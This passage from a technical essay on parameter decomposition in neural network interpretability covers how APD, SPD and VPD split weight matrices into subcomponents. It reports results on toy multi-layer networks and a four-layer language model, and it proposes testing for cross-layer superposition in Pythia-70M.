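$$W^l \approx \sum_c u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top$$

A subcomponent takes the inner product of its input with the direction $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Subcomponents in different matrices can then be grouped into larger components if they are used on the same inputs.

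For each input, a small trained network predicts how important each subcomponent is, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random factor

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

and requires the network's output to stay the same. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always remains intact, while one with $g = 0$ can be scaled to anything between zero and its full size. A penalty on $g$ keeps the number of important subcomponents low.

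### The toy result across layers

Researchers tested both methods on the small trained networks described earlier, which spread functions over two or three MLPs. In the two-layer network, APD found components that used neurons in both layers, and each component was mostly responsible for one function. The decomposition was less clean than for a one-layer network because more components handled two functions.

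SPD found the expected structure in the two-layer network and in a three-layer one that APD could not handle. The input weights of the MLPs split by function, and each function had subcomponents in every layer. All subcomponents of the output weights were important on every input, so SPD treated them as one large component covering all the layers instead of splitting them by function. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the researchers could group the subcomponents only because they already knew which functions the network computed.

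The penalty on importance also favours descriptions that use single layers. A mechanism with one important subcomponent in each of three layers incurs three times the penalty of a mechanism with only one important subcomponent. The subcomponents must still add up to the original weights, so the penalty can't move the mechanism into one layer, but it may affect how the method divides the weights.

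These experiments show that parameter decomposition can find functions spread over layers, but not that the layers work in parallel. In the toy networks, the output for each function uses the same direction in the residual stream as its input, so a later MLP that reads the input probably also reads what earlier MLPs have added to it. The network could be amplifying partial results as well as computing them jointly.

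The read directions $v_c$ could show whether a later subcomponent computes from the inputs or reads earlier layers' results, if the network represents inputs and results along separate directions. Suppose the directions of inputs A and B are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and all layers write "A and B" along (0, 0, 1). A later subcomponent with the read direction (1, 1, 0) computes its part from the inputs, while one with (0, 0, 1) reads what earlier layers have written. Grouping subcomponents by when they are important can't distinguish the two, because both would be important on the same inputs.

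### Parameter decomposition of language models

Early work on transformers used small models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) includes a toy transformer with a 16-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs. It learns induction, which means copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) is the largest step so far. It decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which extends SPD by also searching for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. The search matters because two subcomponents may have effects of +2 and −2 that cancel. Removing both does nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both should count as important.

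They split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. Each token needed an average of 205 of them. Many had a recognisable role, including some that combined the work of several attention heads in one layer.

Parameter decomposition also leaves something out. The table gives the model's loss when only part of the decomposition is in place. The last column shows the share of its training compute the model had used when it reached that loss.

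| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover weights | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly scaled | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The leftover weights therefore matter little, but an explanation that uses only the important subcomponents omits much more. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can change the output drastically. When an adversary chose which ones to remove, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, because an adversary can exploit random interference between unused mechanisms, but they think their decomposition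 should be more robust than it is.

VPD increased the model's loss less than transcoders did with the same number of active units. Part of this advantage came from training on the model's output. The advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same objective to train and test all the methods, across a range of objectives. VPD performed better when the test objective differed from the training objective.

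Each subcomponent lies in a single weight matrix, which is the main limit on using the method to test for cross-layer superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group subcomponents into larger components, but rarely used it because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. Their graphs show influence between layers, but not whether those layers compute a feature in parallel. The study is therefore not evidence for or against cross-layer superposition.

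A commenter in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expected the method to have trouble separating circuits in one layer that are all active on every token. Grouping subcomponents using the agreement prompts poses a similar problem, since nearly every mechanism for the task is active on all of them. Researchers would need to group the subcomponents using much more varied text, then examine the groups on the agreement task.

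*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes components by what they read from and write to the activations, which is the information needed to tell joint computation from amplification. In one attention head, a component that reads the name "John" strongly affects another that writes a signal for duplicate names. Both components are in the same head, so the example does not test computation across layers.

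Pythia-70M would be a more practical target than Gemma 2 2B, which is about 40 times as large as the model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Pythia-70M is about the same size as their model, and Marks and colleagues have already traced its circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. Residual-stream errors are essential to that circuit too. A researcher could decompose the weights of Pythia-70M's six layers, find the subcomponents that write to the number latents in late layers, and check whether those subcomponents read the number feature's inputs or an earlier version of the feature itself.
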